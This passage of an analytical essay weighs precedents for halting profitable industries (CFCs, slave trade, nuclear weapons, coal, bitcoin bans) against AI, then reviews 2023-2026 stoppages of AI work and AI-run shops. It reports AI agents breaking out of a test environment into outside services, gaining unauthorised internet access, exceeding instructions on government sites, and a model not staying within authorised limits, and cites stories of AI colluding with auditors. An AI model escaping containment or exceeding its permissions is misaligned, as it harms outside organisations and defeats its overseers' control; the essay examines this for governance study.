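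These cases weaken the claim that no government will destroy a profitable industry that its customers like. They are weaker evidence against the claim that no country will halt an industry alone while its rivals continue it, because China gave up little by sending miners to Kazakhstan or Texas. Neither ban affected an industry the Chinese government was relying on to compete with the United States. China's five-year plan, published a few months before the bans, listed artificial intelligence and semiconductors among the country's priorities.

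## How AI researchers have used these precedents, 2021 to 2026

In 2021, the year of China's bans, writers on AI risk were arguing about whether any government would ban dangerous AI. The answer seemed to depend on whether AI is more like nuclear weapons or fossil fuels.

### Nuclear weapons or fossil fuels

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The United States and the Soviet Union could have used them whenever they offered a brief advantage in a conflict, but both governments feared the consequences. If AI is like this, a series of worsening accidents would frighten governments into stopping the companies, and a scenario in which nobody reacts is implausible.

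Fossil fuels suggest the opposite. Scientists had plausible evidence by the 1960s that burning them would warm the planet, but the world burned more of them because they were so useful. AI could raise economic growth by more than any earlier technology, so people may tolerate its dangers too.

The nuclear comparison fits only if people have already seen a smaller version of the disaster, as they had at Hiroshima, the harm would soon follow the mistake, and leaders are sure beforehand that deployment would be catastrophic. The fossil-fuel comparison fits better if profits arrive years before the damage and most of the damage falls on other people. A strong public backlash would weaken the fossil-fuel comparison, even if the anger were about unemployment rather than loss of control. Critch's production web looks much more like the fossil-fuel case, since the benefits come first and the damage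 last.

The outcome also depends on how well engineers can repair AI systems that misbehave. There is no disaster if repairs always work, and if they never work, many accidents happen early and probably provoke a halt. The danger is that repairs work until the systems become too capable, because each success reassures people and they hand over more decisions. Christiano's story of the factories that collude with their auditors is an example.

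### Technologies that nobody built

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal researcher Matthijs Maas looked more systematically at technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many at the time thought them inevitable. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread "death dust". The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Governments also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they had started or considered.

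Maas thinks that lists like his undercount restraint, because people remember the dangerous weapons that were built better than the ones that were not. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked, when people actually abandoned it for other reasons.

Some readers thought Maas had made the opposite mistake. He attributes the decline of early electric cars in America to buyers who came to see petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. Critics replied that the batteries were too weak. Batteries have improved about fivefold since 1990 alone, so buyers in the 1900s who wanted to travel far had good reason to choose petrol. Cost was also one reason nuclear-powered aircraft, another of his examples, were abandoned. Maas accepts that in some cases developers thought a technology unworkable or too expensive, but he finds a few in which they were worried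 about the risks, their treaty commitments or public opinion.

We can count a case as restraint only if we know that the people who stopped expected the technology to work and make a profit. That is often hard to establish for a machine that nobody built. It is much easier for the slave trade, leaded petrol and CFCs, which were all making money when governments restricted them. Those industries are therefore better evidence about AI-run companies than most of the cases on Maas's longer list.

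Maas was cautious about applying his cases to AI. Past developers found it easier to stop when a technology took a long time to assemble, earned nothing before it was finished and belonged to a single institution, or when the public disliked it. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each version while they work on the next.

### Is AI an arms race?

Later that year Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down as too ambitious, even though some of them planned to design a perfectly good superintelligence. She argued that societies often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year. Early genetic engineers agreed to suspend some of their experiments. Countries have avoided editing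 human embryos for reproduction without a treaty, and China imprisoned the scientist who did it.

She also thinks economic pressure is weaker than people assume, even when nobody is trying to hold a technology back. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. This is a fair point about unproven inventions, but it applies less well to Critch's companies, whose managers can see automated rivals taking their customers.

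The most common objection to slowing down was that a less careful rival would get there first. Grace replied that AI may not be an arms race. In her simplest model of an arms race, each of two players can build a weapon or pass. Building uses 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. Building is always the better choice because it earns 9 instead of nothing if the rival passes, and loses 1 instead of 10 if the rival builds.

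She then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that both players lose everything. The table gives one player's average result.

| This player's choice | Rival passes | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Now each player's best choice is to do whatever the rival does. If both pass, neither gains by switching, so an agreement to hold back could last. But a player who expects the rival to build does better by building too. With these payoffs, building is better whatever the rival does if the chance of destruction is below 45 per cent, and passing is better whatever the rival does if it is above 90 per cent.

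Grace says that the payoffs are made up. If each player lost 100 units from destruction instead of 10, the lower threshold would drop from 45 to about 8 per cent, but the upper one would stay at 90. A worse disaster would therefore make it easier for the two sides to keep an agreement, but would do almost nothing to reassure a player convinced that the other side will build.

In Grace's models, players act on the danger they believe in, whatever the true risk. Until late in the production web story, people would think the chance of destruction was low enough that they were in an ordinary arms race. Under Grace's models, a halt is more plausible if governments learn the true chance early.

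According to *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, the idea of slowing AI down became far more popular among people worried about AI after this essay. Some of them still objected that most arguments for slowing AI would also have stopped many harmless technologies, and that technical progress has done more for humanity than anything else.

### Three technologies that people resisted

In 2023 AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* drew general lessons from Jeffrey Heninger's case studies of nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials. Geoengineering here means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. It might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion, but climate scientists and campaigners have prevented even small experiments. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect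 volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

AI Impacts thinks that social norms accounted for much of the restraint, especially where regulations backed them up. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of the regulator would have lost its standing among doctors and perhaps gone out of business. Scientists have particular influence while a technology is new, because politicians and the public defer to them. They can also end a taboo quickly. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

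Accidents and scandals matter for a long time. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and critics of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades. But AI Impacts could not tell how much such events caused the restraint and how much they only gave opponents good examples. Restricting a technology's use also slows its development, since engineers who build fewer reactors, for example, learn less about building them cheaply.

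AI Impacts' biggest doubt was whether anyone had been strongly tempted. Society would gain a great deal from cleaner air, but a utility cannot charge people for it. Pfizer might have earned little extra by selling its vaccine two months earlier. If so, the temptation people resisted was nearer $10 billion than $1 trillion. This seriously weakens the three cases as evidence against the no-intervention premise, because the owners of AI-run companies would collect the profits themselves. AI Impacts expected the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering.

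It also noted that officials can recognise a half-built reactor, whereas a data centre training a dangerous AI system may look much like one updating a search engine. Two reactors are about twice as risky as one, so a norm that prevents most reactors from being built has largely succeeded, but a single AI system might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Can regulation stop one industry and leave the rest alone?

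Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett, who both opposed a long pause in AI development, feared that enforcing one would take a world government or a police state. Heninger's cases suggest a less drastic possibility, in which regulation slows one industry to a stop while the others carry on. None of the reactors that American utilities started after 1978 was finished until 2023, yet the rest of the economy kept growing.

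The reasoning is that most innovation in an industry happens in a few cities with skilled people, investors and reliable courts. If regulators crush one of these clusters, it usually doesn't reappear elsewhere. Russia and China approved Covid-19 vaccines before Western countries did, but theirs were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West. Rules against inventing something therefore work better than rules against copying it, since copying takes less skill and carries less risk.

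This is a good argument for stopping AI systems that do not exist yet, but a much weaker one for halting AI-run companies, because by the time anyone wants to halt them the software exists and other companies can copy it. Critch's version 1a begins with a published algorithm. China's ban on bitcoin mining is also a counterexample, since many miners moved abroad within months. Rules against developing something can also be broken in secret, as when the Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons and went on developing them. Most of the evidence for successful pauses covers about fifty years at most, though a pause that long would outlast any of the stories.

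### How fast countries have given up fossil fuels

The claim that people never give up a fuel as useful as coal or oil is easier to test than most, because governments record how they generate electricity. In *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline*, Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell (2021) examined 105 countries and the main world regions from 1960 to 2018. They looked for ten-year periods when a country's electricity generation from coal, oil or gas fell, and measured the fall as a share of its total electricity supply. If coal generation falls from 40 units to 25 while the total stays at 100, the decline is 15 per cent.

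They found 147 declines of more than 5 per cent, including several that governments had pledged but not yet carried out. Declines were slower in larger electricity systems.

| Electricity system | Fastest declines over ten years |
|---|---|
| Under 50 terawatt-hours a year | 10 of the 11 declines above 30 per cent |
| 100 to 1,000 | Almost all below 25 per cent; British coal, 30 per cent (2007–17) |
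| Over 1,000 | Rarely above 10 per cent; American coal, 19 per cent (2008–18) |
| The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | Coal, 11 per cent (2008–18) |
| The world | Oil, 5 per cent (1977–87) |

Most of the fastest declines in fossil fuel use happened where there was a cheap or familiar substitute. After the oil embargoes of the 1970s, governments worried about relying on imported oil and replaced it with coal or nuclear power. Later, Britain and the United States found large amounts of gas at home and burned less coal. Wind and solar power replaced coal in several rich countries, but only while demand for electricity was flat or falling. In the former Soviet countries, fossil fuel use fell because their economies collapsed.

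In scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, the typical fall in Asian coal power between 2020 and 2030 is 31 per cent. Vinichenko and colleagues found no precedent in any large system for the fall in 23 of the 35 scenarios. Asia's coal plants were on average only 12 years old in 2020, whereas those in the OECD were 31 years old when their decline began. The researchers warn that new technologies, policies and attitudes can make the future differ from the past.

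Few of these declines began with a decision to end an industry. Deliberately ending one, which researchers call "exnovation", is usually slow because it strands mines and power plants, and the workers and towns that depend on them resist. British coal took more than half a century to decline. Germany's phase-out started in the 1980s, and in 2021 it still looked likely to take decades. Some governments have joined the Powering Past Coal Alliance and promised to stop using coal power without carbon capture, but most of them represent wealthy countries with old plants. Their planned phase-outs are no faster than those that countries of similar size have already achieved.

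The record therefore changes the fossil-fuel comparison. Countries have cut very useful fuels, some within a decade, but they nearly always had another fuel or needed less electricity. Rivalry between countries, the strongest reason for inaction in the AI stories, helped because governments wanted to stop depending on foreign oil. A government that feared depending on foreign AI companies might react similarly, though it would probably build its own instead of doing without.

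### Precedents in the arguments for a ban, 2025 and 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone, and they want an international ban. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the book's companion website, they point out that the United States heavily regulates nuclear power, drugs and housing, and that every state makes hairdressers pass a licensing exam. They think much of this regulation is harmful, but that it would be absurd to restrain medicine and housing and not the one technology that could kill everybody.

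Their examples show that governments readily obstruct businesses without halting them. Americans can still buy houses and get haircuts. Only nuclear power comes close to a halt, and even there the existing reactors kept running. The ban they propose is also narrower than a halt to AI-run companies, since it would stop research into more capable AI but let people keep using today's chatbots.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* expects other countries to join if their leaders understand the danger. It notes that even North Korea has never used the nuclear weapons it built in defiance of international law. But if its view of superintelligence is right, building the technology would be enough to cause the disaster, so a single country that defied a ban as North Korea did could bring it about.

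The book uses history mostly as a warning, with leaded petrol and Chernobyl as examples of risks that people played down. In the Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) replied that many predicted catastrophes never happened, from the overpopulation Malthus predicted to the millennium bug. Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. Shariatmadari added that someone who keeps predicting doom can still be right.

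In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute listed nuclear arms control, the bans on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol as precedents for a treaty. He claimed only that these made a treaty less outlandish, and he named several differences. Governments own nuclear weapons, but private companies develop AI. Not everyone sees AI as dangerous yet, and the abilities that make it dangerous also make it valuable.

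He also said that the market for CFCs was worth about $10 billion, while the chipmaker Nvidia was worth $4 trillion. The first figure is for sales, while the second is Nvidia's share value, which reflects the profits that investors expect over many years. Comparing sales with sales would give a smaller gap, though still a large one. One difference favours a treaty, because in Scher's view a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owners too, so a country would gain no advantage by having one.

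The draft treaty that followed, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), draws mainly on arms control, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and a protocol that bans blinding laser weapons. It credits the NPT with limiting the number of nuclear states, but notes that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons anyway. It also treats one superintelligence outside the treaty as comparable to a mass nuclear exchange. By that standard, a treaty that limited superintelligence only as well as the NPT limited nuclear weapons would fail.

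*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also ranks the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as the strongest precedents, because both combine legal duties with inspections. That ranking makes sense for a few laboratories doing secret work. For AI-run companies with millions of customers, the Montreal Protocol is probably a closer precedent, because it dealt with private firms whose products people used every day and gave them time to switch.

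Some attempts to control nuclear technology failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled atomic energy, but the Soviet Union would not accept it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons researchers have drawn from this failure. One is that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. The plan did at least lead governments to discuss international control seriously.

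An AI treaty might also need conditions for ending. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compares the exit terms of agreements including the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, none of which sets conditions under which the whole treaty lapses. The Montreal Protocol did not need them because it was meant to end the use of CFCs permanently. Many advocates of an AI treaty want a pause only until researchers know how to build the systems safely, so its members would have to agree on when that had happened.

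*The Closing Window* (2026), the newest contribution, examines whether governments will still be able to act by the time they want to. It describes a regime that would limit the computing power used to train AI and move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. People could keep using existing systems, because these are not catastrophically dangerous. If dangerous systems already existed, inspectors would also have to monitor their use and track even small clusters that could run them.

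### Counting the failures

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to profit from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its researchers find cases by brainstorming, asking around and reading. The collection leaves out cases in which nobody held back, so it cannot show, for example, how often an accident alarmed the public but nobody held back afterward.

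Nuclear weapons are one of the few cases where someone has tried to count failures as well as successes. Maas reports that governments started or considered between 31 and 38 weapons programmes. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, which would mean that governments gave up about three-quarters of the programmes. The share would fall if we left out those they only considered. Some of the governments that gave up relied on American protection, and no one could offer that to a company that stops using AI.

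No list of past disasters can include one that killed everyone. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risk, suggested a way to check whether this has distorted the record of nuclear near misses. If nuclear war would have killed everyone, survivors should find few close calls from the years with the largest arsenals, because most histories with close calls in those years would have ended in extinction. The record has many close calls from those years, which Sandberg found mildly reassuring. The evidence is thin, however, because it depends on a few incidents and on which ones governments have made public.

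A collection of successes can still show which steps led to a halt, as the documents on CFCs do. But researchers cannot use it to estimate the chance that the next attempt will succeed. Maas's missing cases of restraint do not make up for AI Impacts' missing failures, because nobody knows how many there are of either.

Comparisons that start from a fixed group avoid much of this problem. Vinichenko and colleagues began with every country above a certain size, so they could say that large systems declined more slowly. Falkner's comparison of the industries that bought CFCs also included the slow ones. Someone could do the same for technology by listing every industry that a national legislature seriously considered banning over some period and recording what became of each.

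## Stoppages of AI work, 2023 to 2026

Legislatures have considered banning AI, but nobody has halted the industry as a whole. Governments and AI companies have stopped parts of it. They have blocked a chatbot in one country, withdrawn a new model, suspended training and frozen approvals for data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on.

| What stopped | Who decided | When it stopped | When it resumed |
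|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Italy's data protection authority | 31 March 2023 | 28 April 2023 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | 12 June 2026 | 1 July 2026 for Fable 5 |
| OpenAI's training of models meant for release | OpenAI | Summer 2026 | After two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run | OpenAI | Summer 2026 | 28 August 2026 |
| Anthropic's riskier training | Anthropic | Summer 2026 | After several weeks |
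| Grid approvals for large Texas data centres | Grid operator, after the governor's order | 3 August 2026 | No public sign by 28 November |
| Environmental permits for Texas data centres | Governor | 21 September 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Training of OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI | 20 September 2026 | 1 October 2026 |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Before its planned October launch | Still held back on 18 November |

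### Italy blocks ChatGPT

In March 2023 a fault at OpenAI exposed some ChatGPT users' conversation titles and payment details. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting such data to train the system and did not check users' ages. OpenAI risked a fine of up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, so it blocked visitors from Italy. The authority let the service return four weeks later, after OpenAI had added an age check, a clearer privacy notice and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

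In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured one effect of Italy's block on ChatGPT, using the output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers published about half as much code as before in the first two working days of the block, then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools that disguise a user's location. Published code is a rough measure of productivity, but the quick recovery suggests that many people soon got round the block or managed without ChatGPT, which was only four months old.

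### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The AI company Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive security work. On Friday 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not check users' nationality quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

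Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a gap in Fable 5's safeguards. In his letter to the company, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick mentioned the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models (The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). He relied on a 2018 law about exports of emerging technologies and threatened criminal and civil penalties. One specialist said the department had never used this power. Others doubted that it applied, because customers use AI models over the internet and companies do not generally export them.

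Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. The company's tests found that many less capable models, including some from other companies, could identify the same software flaws. It argued that applying this standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. The government did not apply the standard to everyone, although OpenAI also received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as DW reports.

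Politics may have played a part in the decision. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist. Brad Carson, who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models but complained that this decision followed no clear rules. A Pentagon official defended the decision in a post quoted in LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, writing that some things matter more than "revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation". Anthropic had recently filed for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public.

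Anthropic's engineers then met officials almost every day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter to close the gap, though the filter also blocks more harmless requests. It promised the government early access to future models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for their research. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

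Customers lost a model that had been on sale for three days, and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. The episode shows that a government can take an AI product off the market within hours, but it hardly tests whether people would tolerate losing one they depend on.

Anthropic had asked for a statutory process for blocking unsafe models, and the European Union has one. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It can evaluate a model and require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to restrict or recall applies to models offered in Europe, so an American company could lose the European market and still train and sell its models at home.

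### OpenAI stops and restarts its training

OpenAI paused internal access to one model before its larger stoppages of 2026. The model could work on a problem for a long time, and employees saw new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company used these failures to design better tests.

In July, OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, broke out of a test environment and into the systems of five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. Staff then checked each project before letting it resume.

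OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, while smaller runs and tests continued, according to Fortune (2026). By then it had a second reason for caution, because early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety rules.

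OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no dollar figure. New monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models, much as AI systems take over the monitoring in Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*.

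OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September, so the summer pauses delayed its main product by weeks at most. Still, it had stopped some training on its own, while its closest rival said it did not need to pause its most capable models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this might put the two companies on different release schedules as both prepared to go public. OpenAI's decision is some evidence against the claim that no company slows down alone, but it had more than one motive, since its agents had broken into other companies' systems and another such incident could have brought lawsuits and stricter regulation. The company described the new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

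The second stoppage began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access that OpenAI had not authorised. The company then suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It announced the suspension on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites during the summer, so early reports linked the two events. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to have to pause again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

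The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the pause began. OpenAI announced the restart three weeks later. It had used teams of its own agents to look for weaknesses in its defences and had repaired those they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The public therefore has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of what stopped and whether it was safe to restart.

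OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that the company had shelved the model's October release because it did not reliably stay within what testers had authorised. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still gave it as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time. The earlier GPT-6 Astra remained on sale, so OpenAI lost an improvement to its main product but kept the product's income.

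### Anthropic drops a pledge, then pauses anyway

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. A new version without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company in a close race would thus keep going for the same reason as the companies in Critch's stories.

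On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests. In mid-August it argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. But on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted its external hacking tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

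Anthropic's decision to give up a general promise to stop is consistent with its later decisions to stop particular activities after something went wrong. OpenAI's pauses followed the same pattern, and both companies could resume once they had fixed specific faults. A company would find it much harder to pause over a danger with no obvious fix, because it could not tell investors when work would resume.

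### Texas freezes data centres

The longest stoppage began on 3 August 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of all data centres waiting to connect to the state's main power grid. Abbott, a Republican, had welcomed the AI industry, and the stoppage was unrelated to how AI systems behave. The grid operator, ERCOT, immediately suspended its first group review of large electricity users. It also stopped approving power for data centres and cryptocurrency mines that would use 75 megawatts or more.

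Projects in the queue had asked for about 474 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). The Texas grid has never supplied much more than 90 gigawatts at once. Many of these projects exist only on paper, and in September ERCOT excluded 373 of them from its first review. But the 204 projects in its top tier would need 66.4 gigawatts, nearly three-quarters of the grid's record peak.

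Residents complained about water use, noise and electricity bills. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres as well, with no fixed end date (Mondaq, *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting*, 2026). He also wanted data centres to pay for all the electrical infrastructure they need, so that households would not.

Permits resumed on 16 November, and SpaceX soon received one for a $24 billion data centre. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* points out that the resumption ended only the second of two pauses, though some reports took it as the end of the freeze, and that by 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the first. ERCOT must file its findings by 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners plan to discuss them a week later.

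*Data center audit lacks specifics* (Cobler, 2026) reports that industry leaders praised the audit, while policy specialists doubted it would do much to limit growth. Established developers might even benefit if the audit removes speculative projects from the queue, much as stricter lead limits favoured large refiners.

Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised an immediate moratorium on data centres until lawmakers write stricter rules. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that she takes office in January. Voters had many other reasons to choose her, but leaders of both parties evidently thought restricting data centres would be popular.

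Texas could enforce its freeze because large data centres need a grid connection, just as Sichuan's officials could close bitcoin mines by cutting off their power. The freeze covers only new connections, so existing data centres keep running, and developers can still build in other states.

### Calls to slow down, and the answer from Washington

In March 2023 an open letter asked every AI laboratory to pause its most advanced training for six months, and none announced a pause. By September 2026 some of the companies' own leaders were calling for a slowdown. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps: companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate its pace, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman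 of OpenAI promised to match it, and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown, although his company had delayed a model over safety concerns.

The first step is the cheapest because a company can admit evaluators without giving up sales. The second would cost money, and each company has reason to wait for the others, so that step needs an agreement or a law.

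President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". He said the people who wanted it to were trying to stop American progress because the country was "leading China by a lot". Yet his administration had suspended Fable 5 three months earlier. Officials were thinking about foreign rivals in both cases. Fear of China is a reason both to keep a particular model out of foreign hands and to avoid slowing the industry down.

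On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Earlier that month, OpenAI had asked for mandatory national rules. State laws go further than the accord but fall well short of halting AI work. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

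### How entrenched the industry is

OpenAI's annualised revenue, a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, rose from about $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in late September 2026. Reuters, citing a source, reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If both reports are right, the two companies' combined annualised revenue equals about 0.4 per cent of American national income. West Indian sugar's share of British national income was about ten times as large when Parliament banned the slave trade.

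A halt would cost more than sales suggest, because investors have paid for growth that has not happened yet. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined total of about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before. That equals more than 2 per cent of American output, though some of the money goes abroad and not all of it is for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also have almost no business besides AI, whereas CFCs were a sideline for DuPont.

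Investment on this scale also creates local supporters. In the same newsletter that discussed pacing its models, OpenAI announced that it had joined an 8-gigawatt project in southern Ohio. It expects the project to support 35,000 construction jobs and 2,500 permanent ones, and it is adding a $40 million community fund. The jobs and the fund will give people in Pike County who might have objected to a data centre, and their representatives in Congress, a reason to defend it.

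Dependence on AI is growing more slowly. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to Census figures cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in August 2026. About four in five firms still reported working without it.

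## Would the same conditions hold for companies run by AI?

At most firms that use AI in late 2026, people still decide what to sell, whom to hire and how much to spend. A few firms come close to the AI-run companies in Critch's stories, and some of those have published results.

### Shops, cafés and start-ups with an AI in charge

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems by putting them in charge of real businesses, began with vending machines. By August 2025 it had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. AI agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), and people helped with restocking for a fee.

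In April 2026 Andon gave an agent $21,000 and a café in Stockholm. The agent arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that within about a month the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000. One of Andon's staff blamed the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, saying that the agent forgot old orders when they dropped out of the window.

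Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, opened the same month with $100,000, three human employees and an AI manager called Luna. After four months it was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop. In August it decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after Andon's staff prompted it to look up an attendance policy that Luna had written and lost track of. People at Andon reviewed the decision and carried it out. Andon is the workers' legal employer, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*.

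Andon opened the platform behind these businesses to outside users in September, and admitted that the businesses on it still lost money (*Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес*, 2026). In a stricter test, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Together the businesses made 12 sales worth $826 and lost $2,742, before the cost of computing (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). One that offered same-day printing of funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. OpenAI's model came first because it lost the least, which it did by selling nothing. The trial lasted only three days, and plenty of human-run shops lose money for longer than that.

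A system that takes over an existing business has an easier start. The start-up Skyfall AI bought three businesses and put its own system in charge. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that monthly revenue has since risen by 127.7 per cent at one, while at another it is still 3 per cent below its level at purchase. These figures don't show whether the businesses make a profit.

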